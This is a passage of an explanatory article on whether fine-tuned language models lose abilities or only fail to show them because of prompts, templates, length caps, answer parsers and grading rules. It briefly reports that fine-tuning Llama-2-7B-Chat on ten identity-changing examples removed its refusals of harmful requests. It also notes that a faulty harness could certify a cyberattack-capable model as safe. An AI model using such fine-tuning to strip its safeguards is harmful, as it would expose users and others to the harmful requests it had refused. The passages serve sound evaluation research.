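# Telling lost ability from failed elicitation in fine-tuned language models

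## How a tuned model gets its score

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers usually train a model in two phases, a long general one and then a shorter one, called fine-tuning, that adapts it to a purpose such as conversation, medicine or programming. They compare the versions on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers.

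A tuned model sometimes scores worse than the model it came from on a subject that nobody meant to change. The drop can come from a damaged ability, which is the natural explanation, or from a fault in almost any part of the software used to produce the score.

### From base model to tuned model

In the first phase, pretraining, a model is trained only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models for phones and laptops, reports using 10 to 12 trillion tokens for this phase. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions, because some documents, such as exam papers, list one question after another.

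Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on prompts paired with the responses it should give. Liquid AI used about 5.4 million such samples for most of its models, partly to improve skills and partly to teach the format of a conversation. A further stage used about 700,000 conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several attempts without a reply to copy, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. If the reward depends only on the final number, the format of the rest of the response can change during training. Rewarding a certain tag teaches the model to use it, and the model may then keep using it in tests that require a different format.

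All these methods can adjust every weight in the network, where a weight is a number set by training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each large weight matrix W and adds a correction, called an adapter, built from two thin matrices B and A. The layer then uses W + (α/r)BA, where the rank r is small and α sets the strength of the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training few weights can still change behaviour a lot, and the placement of the adapters matters. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the base model Llama-3.1-8B did not keep to a conversation format until the adapters also covered its output layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities.

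A model tuned to follow requests, called an instruction-tuned or chat model, does not always outscore its base model. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that the tuned model's advantage on mathematics tests depended strongly on model size and on whether the prompt included worked examples.

### One question through the harness

The software that runs a benchmark is a harness. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and wrote the score of a model m as a nest of functions:

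S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the set of questions, P is the prompt, I is running the model, E is extracting and grading its answers, and A is averaging the grades. The tuned model is involved only in stage I. Across the five stages, the audit found 15 recurring faults that can change a score even when the model's abilities stay the same.

An invented test item asks what twelve pens cost if three cost £2. The options are A, £6; B, £8; C, £9; and D, £12, and the correct answer is B. Tuning cannot change the item, but the tuning data may contain it or a near copy, in which case the score rises even though the model hasn't improved at arithmetic.

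The harness first puts the item into a prompt template. One common template prints the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". Another, the cloze style, leaves out the options and checks which of the four answers is the most likely continuation. Either may begin with a few solved questions (few-shot prompting) to show the model the expected form. Base models tend to copy such patterns because pretraining mostly rewards doing so. Tuning can weaken this tendency. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, staff of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, told ChuckMcSneed, a user who had complained, that models with too much instruction tuning were losing the ability to pick up an answer format from examples.

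For a chat model, the harness should add a second wrapping, the chat template, which puts special control tokens around each message to mark whether the user or the model is speaking. The template may put a system prompt, a general instruction, before all the messages, and it usually ends with a marker that opens the model's reply. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message. The tokens differ between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, shows two chat models with the same base but quite different markers. In the popular harness that lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* documents, the evaluator has to switch the template on. Forgetting it or choosing the wrong one triggers no warning. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), the post that introduced the feature, called this "a silent error".

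*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) studies language models as raters in research on occupations. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-9B on prompts that asked for one rating at a time. In one trial run, a chat-template flag was set wrongly when they asked the tuned model for lists of ratings. The model returned a single rating instead, and only 22.7% of the list answers were readable. The server returned no error, but the researchers noticed the problem, discarded the run and repeated it with the right flag.

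A model's own template does not always give it the best score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that the template lowered accuracy on 200 mathematics questions for all six models tested. Base models also vary in how they respond to chat formatting. It made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), whereas *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports that the larger Qwen3-8B handled the template correctly before any tuning. No prompt format is therefore neutral by default when comparing a model before and after tuning, because the same format can handicap one version and help the other.

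### Two ways to read an answer

Once the prompt is ready, the harness can score the model in one of two ways. In the first, the model writes until it produces an end token or a stop sequence, or reaches a length cap. Tuning often changes how much a model writes before it answers, especially when it teaches the model to reason at length, and the cap can then greatly affect the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school-level word problems and varied only the cap. Accuracy was 0.08% at 8 tokens, 51.55% at 256 tokens, where 59.2% of the answers were cut off, and 93.18% at 1,024 tokens. Stop sequences can also lower scores. One benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues stopped generation at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 produced inside its preliminary reasoning, so the harness received nothing to grade. Letting the model finish and removing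 the reasoning before extracting the answer raised the score by 85.9 percentage points.

The other path needs no written answer. The harness reads off the probability that the model gives to each option and takes the highest. For an option y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, following a prompt x, it adds up logarithms:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each token's log-probability is negative or zero, so summing them puts long options at a disadvantage, and many harnesses divide by length to compensate. If the options are single letters, the sum is just the log-probability of A, B, C or D as the next token. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that scoring options by probability suits weak models and base models, which may rank options sensibly without being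 able to write a usable answer.

First-token scoring suits a chat model less well. A model that has learned to open with "Let's work this out" gives little probability to any answer letter in first position, and its ranking of the letters there may not match the answer it would go on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers and found that the scores badly misrepresented the answers of instruction-tuned models. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Verma got 77.20% from Qwen3-14B by reading its text and 21.10% by scoring the first letter after a chat template. Guessing would give about 25%. The gap was smaller for a Llama model (12.6 points) and a Mistral model (1.6 points). In the cybersecurity audit, changing the scoring method moved the worst-affected model by 40.9 points but the median affected model by only 2.8.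 The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when an evaluator scores the base model by probabilities and the tuned one by text, as may happen when the tuned model is available only through a commercial interface that does not reveal probabilities.

### From text to a number

When a model answers in free text, the harness must find the answer in it, usually with a regular expression, a search pattern such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. Verma applied three plausible patterns to the same outputs from Qwen3-8B and got scores of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. The lowest came from a loose rule that often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Tuning changes a model's phrasing, so a pattern that fitted the old phrasing may miss the new one. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports failure rates on a single benchmark ranging from near zero to over 90%, depending on the model. Liquid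 AI saw small models fail tests on format alone, so it wrote its own harness to accommodate the quirks of several model families. This is a reasonable fix, but a developer who writes the parser for its own model's test could also use it to inflate the score.

At the grading step, an exact string comparison treats "£8.00", "8" and "eight pounds" as different answers. Even graders that can process algebra sometimes reject correct answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the old grader marked 0.333333 wrong when the key was 1/3. A model whose tuning data favoured decimals would lose marks there for its notation.

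Last, the harness averages the results, which requires a rule for answers it could not read. The old leaderboard counted them as wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves them out, which made little difference there because 99.9% were readable. *ABCD* (2026) substitutes a random choice. If a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right and 10 wrong, and its other 30 answers are unreadable, it scores 60% under the first rule, 86% under the second and, on average, 67.5% under the third. If tuning has made more answers unreadable, the rule determines how much of that change appears in the score, and leaving those answers out may hide it altogether.

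### Which link broke?

Much of this evidence comes from changing the test while keeping the model the same. It shows how much elicitation alone can change a score, but gives little indication of how often fine-tuning lowers a score by disrupting elicitation. Each drop therefore has to be investigated individually.

Suppose a model's answer is marked correct only if the model tries a suitable method, reasons correctly with it, and gives an answer the test harness can read. The model's score is then the product of the success rates for these three steps, if each rate is measured only on cases that passed any previous steps.

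| Invented case | Attempts the method | Reasons correctly | Gives a readable answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Answer format changed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Method mostly dropped | 0.485 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning worse | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

In the second row, the score has halved even though the reasoning is just as good as before. The last two rows have the same score for different reasons, so we can't distinguish the three cases from the score alone. Even with the separate rates, we might not know whether a method the model no longer attempts has been erased or only suppressed. Real models are also more complicated than the table because they guess, and a change of format may disturb their reasoning.

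A faulty pattern takes minutes to rewrite, while lost reasoning may call for new data and another training run. A developer who mistakes the first for the second might discard a good model or spend weeks fixing the wrong problem. Biderman and colleagues describe coming close to this kind of mistake with GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 72.4% in the cloze style but only 26.5%, about the level of guessing, with lettered options. They write that if the lettered style had been the convention at the time, they might well have concluded that their training data was "garbage".

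An evaluator checking whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack risks the opposite mistake. A low score is the welcome result, so nobody has much reason to look for a fault in the harness. But an attacker reading the model's output can find a working answer in a paragraph that the harness's search pattern rejected, so the evaluator could call a model safe even though it can help with an attack.

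## What it means for an ability to be lost

When a search pattern rejects a correct answer, the model hasn't lost the ability. Other low scores have deeper causes, and it is practical to sort them by what an evaluator must do to restore the old score. Suppose a model solved 90% of a set of long-division problems before its developer tuned it on customer-service chats, and solves 10% afterwards. It may be in any of four states.

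| State | What the tuned model does | What restores the score |
|---|---|---|
| Used but not scored | Divides correctly, but the harness cannot read or credit the answer | Grading the same outputs properly |
| Present but not used | Guesses at once instead of working the problem out | A plain instruction, or a first line of working that the evaluator writes for it |
| Suppressed | Tries and fails, although its weights still hold what it needs | A small intervention, such as an unusual prompt, a little training or an edit to the weights |
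| Erased | Tries and fails, because its weights no longer hold what it needs | Learning long division again |

An evaluator can look for unscored answers by rereading saved outputs, and for an unused ability by changing the prompt. It is harder to tell a suppressed ability from an erased one. In both cases, the model's attempts at the task fail, and the distinction depends on what counts as a small intervention. The intervention has to be small because enough training can teach a model almost any skill, including one it never had.

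### Ability at a stated budget

A claim that a model has an ability must therefore specify how much elicitation effort is allowed. Let C(m, s) be the least effort with which any elicitation method brings model m to score s on a task. The model has the ability at effort b if C(m, s) ≤ b. Effort can be measured in attempts, worked examples or training updates, as long as the evaluator says which. A drop in score under one fixed prompt shows only that this prompt no longer suffices. Erasure is a much stronger claim, which requires C to have risen to roughly what it would be for a similar model that never had the ability. If C has risen but is still far below that level, the ability is suppressed.

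*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses a budget of this kind, measured in file size. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score, given access to a particular model. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt pretrained models to strong performance in mathematics, translation and instruction following. Checkpoints from training showed that pretraining made strong performance possible, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training reduced the size needed to less than a kilobyte. If one round of training can shrink the required program this much, another round can presumably make it larger again.

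Suppose two tuned models have both fallen to 10% on long division. With further training, one returns to 90% after 5 updates and the other after 5,000, so at a budget of 100 updates only the first has the ability. Whether the second model's ability was erased depends on how many updates a third model, one that never learned to divide, needs to reach 90%. If the third model also needs 5,000, the second kept nothing useful. If it needs 500,000, the second kept a great deal. If it needs only 5, because the task is easy to learn, then even the first model's quick recovery is no evidence that anything survived.

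Updates are also a poor unit, since a higher learning rate or a larger batch packs more change into each one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits instead. Before each update, they record the model's loss on the next training answer, which equals the number of bits it would take to encode that answer using the model's current predictions. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

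EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

Excess description length, the total loss above the final loss over training, estimates how much usable information training added to the model. Suppose each update uses one example and the final loss is 0.1 bits. If the first model's losses over its five updates are 2.1, 1.6, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.1, its total is 5 bits. If the second model's excess averages half a bit over 5,000 examples, its total is 2,500 bits. The total is a better guide than the step count, though it still depends on the training method and the order of the examples. A small total does not prove that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule, and that learning an answer format causes a separate early change from gaining the ability.

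### A fact that no prompt reaches

A budget also helps with a stranger case, in which a model stores a fact but never states it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models about 1,700 questions on matters such as who wrote a book or which label released a record. They measured knowledge of an answer by ranking. For each question they paired correct answers with plausible wrong ones and computed

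K = (pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs).

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. For an internal score, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, to predict whether an answer is correct. The internal score showed more knowledge than the external scores in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. According to the paper's introduction, in 9% of the questions the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in those samples.

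Such a model counts as knowing the answer if the evaluator may train a classifier and supply a list of candidates that includes the right one, but not if the budget is only 1,000 samples. An evaluator can easily list candidate record labels but has no feasible way to do so for a proof or a long program, so the larger budget is realistic for only some abilities.

The experiment also did not rule out that another prompt could reach these facts, because it used only one wording of each question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, suggest that many "hidden" facts may only need the right context. They count a fact as encoded if the model can state it more than half the time in at least one of two settings that reproduce the Wikipedia text leading up to it. They count it as known only if the model passes the same threshold on each of four differently worded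 questions, two of which run in the reverse direction. On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. "Some prompt works" and "every prompt works" are both reasonable tests of knowledge, but they lead to opposite conclusions about a large share of the same facts.

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to name a word from its definition. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. Told that the word begins with u, it gave the right word in 20 attempts out of 20. Across six models, giving the correct first letter raised success on English words by 50 percentage points over a fresh set of attempts without it. The letter supplies information, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether a model remembered the word or searched a narrower list.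 They describe the original failures only as failures "at this budget", because a limited number of attempts can miss a word that the model is able to produce. A word that a model produces on 10% of attempts will fail to appear in 20 attempts about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and 20 more attempts with no hint recovered 11% of the English failures.

### Spurious forgetting

Retraining is an unreliable way to find out whether fine-tuning has erased something, because the retraining may teach it again. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They then trained it to answer questions about people from that group (Task 0), and after that about 20,000 new people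 (Task 1). Within 150 updates of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

For the recovery experiment, the researchers took the model at many points in training, trained it for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday cannot be inferred from another's, so this training could remind the model how to answer without supplying the answers tested. Recovered accuracy stayed near 100% throughout those first 150 updates and was still 96% at the end of Task 1. The paper's graph shows first-token accuracy for the fall and whole-answer accuracy for the recovery. This difference does not explain the gap between the fallen and recovered accuracy, since Task 0 also ended at 11% on exact match, the paper's default measure.

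The recovery training was long. By the figures in the appendix, half of Task 0 is about 150,000 questions, or some 3,100 updates at the batch size used for fine-tuning. By update count alone, this model resembles the one that needed 5,000. Its recovery still shows that the facts had survived, because no amount of practice on other people's birthdays could have taught the missing ones. The method is much weaker for a skill such as long division, where every practice problem also teaches division.

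Zheng and colleagues report a second recovery from far less data. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that changed how it described its own identity cut its resistance to harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then restored its resistance to about 99%. To judge whether this is recovery, we would want to know how fast a model that had never learned to refuse would learn to do so from the same ten examples.

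They summarize their account as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge", where task alignment is the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. This is a helpful summary, but it is underspecified as an equation because neither term has a unit or a measurement of its own. A sum also lets one term make up for the other, so a perfectly aligned model that knew nothing would still get a decent score. The recovery experiment relies on the opposite assumption, that a model without the facts would score close to zero however well it had learned to answer. A product, like the one used earlier for attempting, reasoning and giving a readable answer, would at least be consistent with that assumption.

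The paper's definitions don't fill the gap. One appendix counts a piece of knowledge as acquired if and only if the model can use it to answer the question. By that definition, the model had lost about 90% of its knowledge after 150 updates, but the paper denies that this knowledge was lost. Another appendix counts knowledge as retained if further fine-tuning on unrelated facts can restore the old performance. This definition restricts what the recovery data may contain but sets no limit on its amount.

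In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace the distinction between lost ability and failed elicitation to psychologists who separated stored memories from accessible ones in the 1960s. They credit Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) with showing that a different prompt can restore abilities a language model seems to have lost.

### A collapse that reverses itself

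In all these cases, somebody had to intervene to bring the ability back. But Palit and colleagues found a setting in which the same fine-tuning that hid the old facts also brought them back, without "replay" (showing the model those facts again).

They also used invented biographies. For each attribute, they split the possible answers at random into two halves. The 2,000 people in set A got their hometowns, employers and so on from one half, and the 2,000 in set B got theirs from the other. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned both sets perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 500 new people. When the new people's answers came from both halves (set C), recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily. When they came only from B's half (set B′), recall of B barely moved at first, but recall of A went through three phases. In the version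 of the network closest to ordinary language models, recall of A fell to 53% by update 30, recovered to 93% as the model learned the new facts, and then gradually fell to 75%.

To explain this, they built a much simpler network, an associative memory, which maps a key (the subject of a fact) to a value (the answer). The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all keys share and eᵢ is a random direction of the fact's own. In real text, the shared part would come from things like similar wording: every question about a hometown resembles every other. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. The network turns a key into a hidden state h = W₁k, rescales h to a fixed length, and uses a second matrix W₂ to turn the result into a probability for each answer.

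The collapse comes from the shared part. When training corrects a new fact, it changes W₁ along that fact's key, which also moves the hidden state of every fact with a similar key. Any two keys overlap by about α, so each old hidden state h_A moves at the rate

dh_A/dt ≈ −α · δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old states move together. They move towards the half of the vocabulary that contains the new answers, because that is the one correction all the new facts agree on. The answers of A then lose to answers from the other half, but they keep their order among themselves. At the bottom of the collapse, this network recalled only 17% of A, yet 93% of A's facts still had their correct answer ranked first within A's own half. If the new answers come from both halves, the shared push largely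 cancels and the collapse disappears.

The recovery comes from the rescaling, which engineers call normalization and which transformers contain as a matter of course. Since the rescaled state has a fixed length, a larger shared shift leaves less room for the part that identifies the individual fact. If the individual part has length 1 and the shift, at right angles to it, has length 3, the whole has length √10, and rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the individual part to 0.32. Early in fine-tuning this helps the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned them, the same squeeze drowns out correct answers, and training starts to undo the shift. If s is the size of the shift and σ the length of the individual part, the direction of change depends on the sign of

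σ · γ_shared − s · γ_individual

Each γ is the margin by which that part of the state favours the correct new answer over the model's current prediction. At first γ_shared is positive and γ_individual is negative, so s grows. Soon γ_shared falls to about zero, because the shift can pick the right half of the vocabulary but not the right answer within it. When γ_individual then turns positive, the expression becomes negative and s shrinks. Without normalization, the second term vanishes and nothing reduces the shift. In simulations of that version, the old facts never returned.

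Erosion instead occurs because keys also overlap slightly through their individual parts, so each new fact pushes each old state a little in a different direction. The equations contain no term that reverses these pushes, so they accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors.

### Removing one direction

Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the simple network is an extreme case by design, so they also tested the explanation on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model pretrained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model recalled under their scoring, and fine-tuned it on either invented people with arbitrary attributes or real products with their manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

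Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, although the training data contained none of them. For every newly correct fact, the model had already ranked the right answer above all other possible answers, but below some continuation that was not an answer. Fine-tuning had only made the model more likely to answer. A score can evidently rise or fall without a change in knowledge, for much the same reason in both cases.

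The researchers next examined the collapse. If a shared shift causes it, that shift should account for the largest single pattern in the change to the weights. For each of 112 weight matrices, they computed the update ΔW = W(now) − W(before) and used singular value decomposition to split it into simple one-direction pieces, ordered by size. They subtracted only the largest piece, which held about 15% of the squared size of a typical update, and tested the edited model without further training.

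| Recall of old facts in OLMo 2 1B (87% before tuning) | As trained | Largest piece removed | Random piece of equal size removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, update 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people, update 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products, update 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products, update 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

With the invented people, some of the old facts returned during training, as the simple network predicts, but with the real products none did. A product's type hints at its maker, so the shared shift remains useful and training does not remove it. The edit still brought most of those facts back, so continued decline during training does not prove that the facts were erased.

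By update 400 the model recalled all the new product facts, but the edit reduced this to 66%. The edit does not simply reverse the training, though. When the edited model recalled 34% of the new facts, it recalled 88% of the old ones, whereas the unedited model had recalled only 73% of the old ones at the same stage of learning.

The last row of the table shows how both kinds of loss can occur in a single run. Recall fell by 32 percentage points, from 87% to 55%. The edit restored 24 of those points, so that portion had been suppressed. The other 8 were either erased or suppressed in a way this edit does not reverse. "Erased" and "suppressed" therefore describe portions of what a model knew, at a given point in training, better than they describe the model as a whole. The evidence so far concerns isolated facts in one small pretrained model, and the proportions may be different for a skill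 like long division.

Tests that give a single verdict on a whole task can be unreliable. In *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Wang (2025) calls forgetting true if the model's internal representations, averaged over the old task, have moved by more than a fixed threshold, and spurious if they have moved less but the answers have become wrong. In the experiments with invented people, the average had moved furthest when performance on the old facts was lowest, although nearly all of those facts were still recoverable. It then moved part of the way back while individual facts were gradually being lost. A threshold on the average would tend to mislead at both points.

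### Forgetting as harm to the user

The discussion so far treats forgetting as a question about what the weights still hold. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it from the user's perspective, as any systematic drift from the original model that harms its abilities, its default behaviour or its reliability in carrying out instructions, regardless of what happened to the underlying knowledge. This is reasonable, because a lawyer whose AI assistant has begun to turn down loosely worded requests gains nothing from learning that the model still has the ability to answer them.

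One test suite sorts behaviour into what a model can do under ideal prompting (CAN), what it does by default (WILL) and how reliably it follows instructions and formats (HOW). When a score drops under WILL, the model often still has the ability but doesn't use it, and a format failure under HOW may leave correct answers unscored. The suite puts both erased and suppressed abilities under CAN and doesn't distinguish between them.

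Across seven models fine-tuned on legal and medical data, the worst damage was often to abilities that a knowledge test does not measure. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge exam but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests. In the Gemma models, supervised fine-tuning on the legal data cut scores for knowledge and skills by 11.3% and willingness to attempt underspecified tasks by 54.9%. Some of the losses were reversible. Llama models' instruction-following fell by 13.5% after supervised fine-tuning, but was only 1.7% below its original level after a further round of training on preferred and rejected replies. That looks like suppression, although the further round drew on a set of 126,000 examples, which is enough to teach the skill again.

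The weak point of the definition is the word "harms". The suite counts shorter answers as forgetting, but many users would welcome them. Thede and colleagues accept that whether a change is good or bad depends on the application, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same model has forgotten anything. The suite's measure of CAN also falls short of the ideal it describes, because it uses standard benchmarks and fixed settings and does not search for each model's best prompt. A drop in CAN may therefore itself be an elicitation failure. A developer who wants to repair a model, or who worries that an outsider could restore an ability it seems to lack, still has to find out whether the model retains the underlying knowledge.

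## Right answers that the grader cannot read

The easiest way to look for a missing ability is to check the model's existing outputs, because better grading is enough to recover any right answers in them.

A parse failure is an output from which the harness extracts no valid answer. It differs from a wrong answer, where the harness extracts an answer that doesn't match the key, and from a refusal, where the model declines to answer. Many benchmarks give all three a zero. In the question about the price of twelve pens, the correct answer is B, £8. The reply "C" is wrong, and "I can't help with that" is a refusal. "Four packs at £2 each, so eight pounds" is right, but a harness that searches for a letter finds nothing. A reply that hits the length cap after "Four packs at" is also a parse failure, but it contains no answer.

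Counting parse failures misses some grading faults. If the model writes "A pack costs £2, so the answer is B", a loosely written pattern may match the opening "A", and the grader would then record a wrong answer instead of a parse failure.

### Seven coding models and one parser

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested seven public models that other groups had tuned to fix bugs in real software projects. The tuning data were records of agents issuing commands, opening files and editing them over many turns. The new tests came from Django, a Python web framework. Django supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark on which these models had improved. The models had to write a missing method (a function that belongs to a class) from a description, complete a half-written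 one, and repair a broken one. With 359 methods for each of the three tasks, the seven models gave 7,539 pairs of results from before and after tuning. The prompt asked for only code, in one marked block. The test harness inserted that code into the file and ran Django's own tests.

The pass rate fell from 52.4% before tuning to 43.1% after. Of the examples that passed before tuning and failed after it, 47.2% ended in output that the harness could not run or in an indentation error, both of which the study counts as format failures. The other 52.8% ended in errors such as a failed test or invalid syntax, which the study counts as mistakes of substance.

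The 47.2% is the share of failures worth re-examining, and a better parser might restore more or less than that. The study sorts failures by error message, and nobody ran the code inside the unreadable outputs, some of which was presumably wrong. Some of the syntax errors, meanwhile, may come from extraction, since a stray word caught up in the extracted code can cause one.

The fall in the average was also spread unevenly across the models. Based on the scores in the paper's main table, SWE-agent-LM-7B accounts for 63% of the net fall and OpenHands LM 32B for another 24%. The paper singles out both models for not following the output format. The other five together fell only from 53.0% to 51.4%.

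On method generation, SWE-agent-LM-7B fell from 52.9% (190 methods) to 5.9% (21 methods). In 113 of the 190 cases that had passed, the harness could no longer run the output because the model now wrapped its code in tags. Another 54 outputs had indentation errors. The same model solved 24.5% of these tasks inside the agent software its developers had tuned it for, so 5.9% understates what it can write.

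The 32-billion-parameter version, tuned on data from the same source, rose from 64.1% to 66.6% and kept 213 of the 230 methods it had solved before. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that a model's capacity determines whether it overfits to the agent format. This explanation is hard to accept because, in their own results, R2EGym-7B-Agent, built on the same 7B model, rose from 52.9% to 54.9% on the same task, while OpenHands had trouble with the format at 32B. The details of the training data probably matter at least as much as size.

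The researchers' own tuning runs isolate the effect better. They trained the 7B base model on method completion, where the correct output is only the missing second half of a method. Its score on that task rose from 51.0% to 64.1%, but it fell from 52.9% to 19.8% on method generation, where the harness needs the whole method, and from 17.8% to 1.4% on repair. They attribute the low scores to overfitting to the output format, which is plausible because all three tasks draw on much the same knowledge of Django.

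### A dollar sign

A parser can also reject most of a model's answers over a single character. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited claims that compressed models, whose weights take up less memory, perform as well as the originals. Singh found a fault in how a standard harness graded GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The harness's strict pattern accepted only four hash marks followed by a number, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct often included a dollar sign, as in "#### $18". The pattern voided 617 of 1,000 responses, and another extractor marked 336 of those correct. Reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

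Singh repeated the comparison on 200 problems under a plan fixed in advance. The model scored 57.5% with the looser of the harness's two built-in patterns and 12.0% with the strict one. All 91 items that changed went from right to wrong under the strict pattern. Switching the pattern thus changed the verdict on 45.5% of the items, compared with an average of 28.7% when the model was replaced with a compressed version.

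This was one small model on one test, and Singh did not tune it, but the same formatting problem could distort a before-and-after comparison. GSM8K's training solutions put a bare number after the hash marks, so a model tuned on them would probably learn to drop the dollar sign. Its score under the strict pattern could then rise by about 33 points without any improvement in arithmetic.

### When answers shrink

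Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, taught new facts to three chat models of about 4 billion parameters. They tuned one copy of each model on 9,600 questions and answers about energy and engineering, and another copy on 9,600 drawn from biomedical articles, then ran all six tuned models on five general benchmarks. Scores fell by 35 points on average on the four benchmarks that require a written answer. On MMLU, which they scored by the probabilities the models gave to the listed options, scores fell by 0.4 points on average and changed by no more than three points for any model.

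| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change (points) | Median words, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions | −44.9 | 190 → 20 |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | −36.0 | 122 → 54 |
| HumanEval+ | Writing short programs | −30.5 | 46 → 23 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | −28.0 | 242 → 42 |
| MMLU | Knowledge, by option probability | −0.4 | none written |

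The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' usual replies to general instructions averaged about 340. The tuned models used the short style for everything else too.

The comparison suggests, but does not establish, that fine-tuning damaged the model's written answers and left its knowledge intact. MMLU's questions are different from those in the other four tests, so both the subject matter and the scoring method vary. Scoring the same questions both ways would have separated the two effects.

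Parse failures also explain only part of the 35 points. IFEval has no answer to extract. When asked for a letter in all lowercase urging a friend to vote, one tuned model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital, and the grader was right to fail it. On MATH-500, a model that cuts its working from 242 words to 42 may well reach a wrong answer and state it in a form the grader can read. In that case the model has stopped using an ability, and a better parser would not restore it. The paper does count the outputs its parser could not read for BBH, where their share rose from 6% to 45%.

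Shi and colleagues prevented most of the damage. Before tuning, each model answered 9,600 general instructions, and during tuning a second training objective kept it close to its original predictions on those answers. The average decline across the five benchmarks shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4. Across the six settings, the protected models produced 72 unreadable BBH outputs, compared with 96 from the untuned models, though they still gave 11 fewer right answers than the untuned models. So a model can learn the new facts and keep its old way of answering. The result doesn't show what the damaged models had retained, because the protected ones came from separate training runs.

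### A judge that always gives a verdict

Because search patterns are brittle, many evaluators use a second language model as the grader, since it can handle any phrasing. Such a judge may return a verdict even when there is nothing to judge. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, judged the replies.

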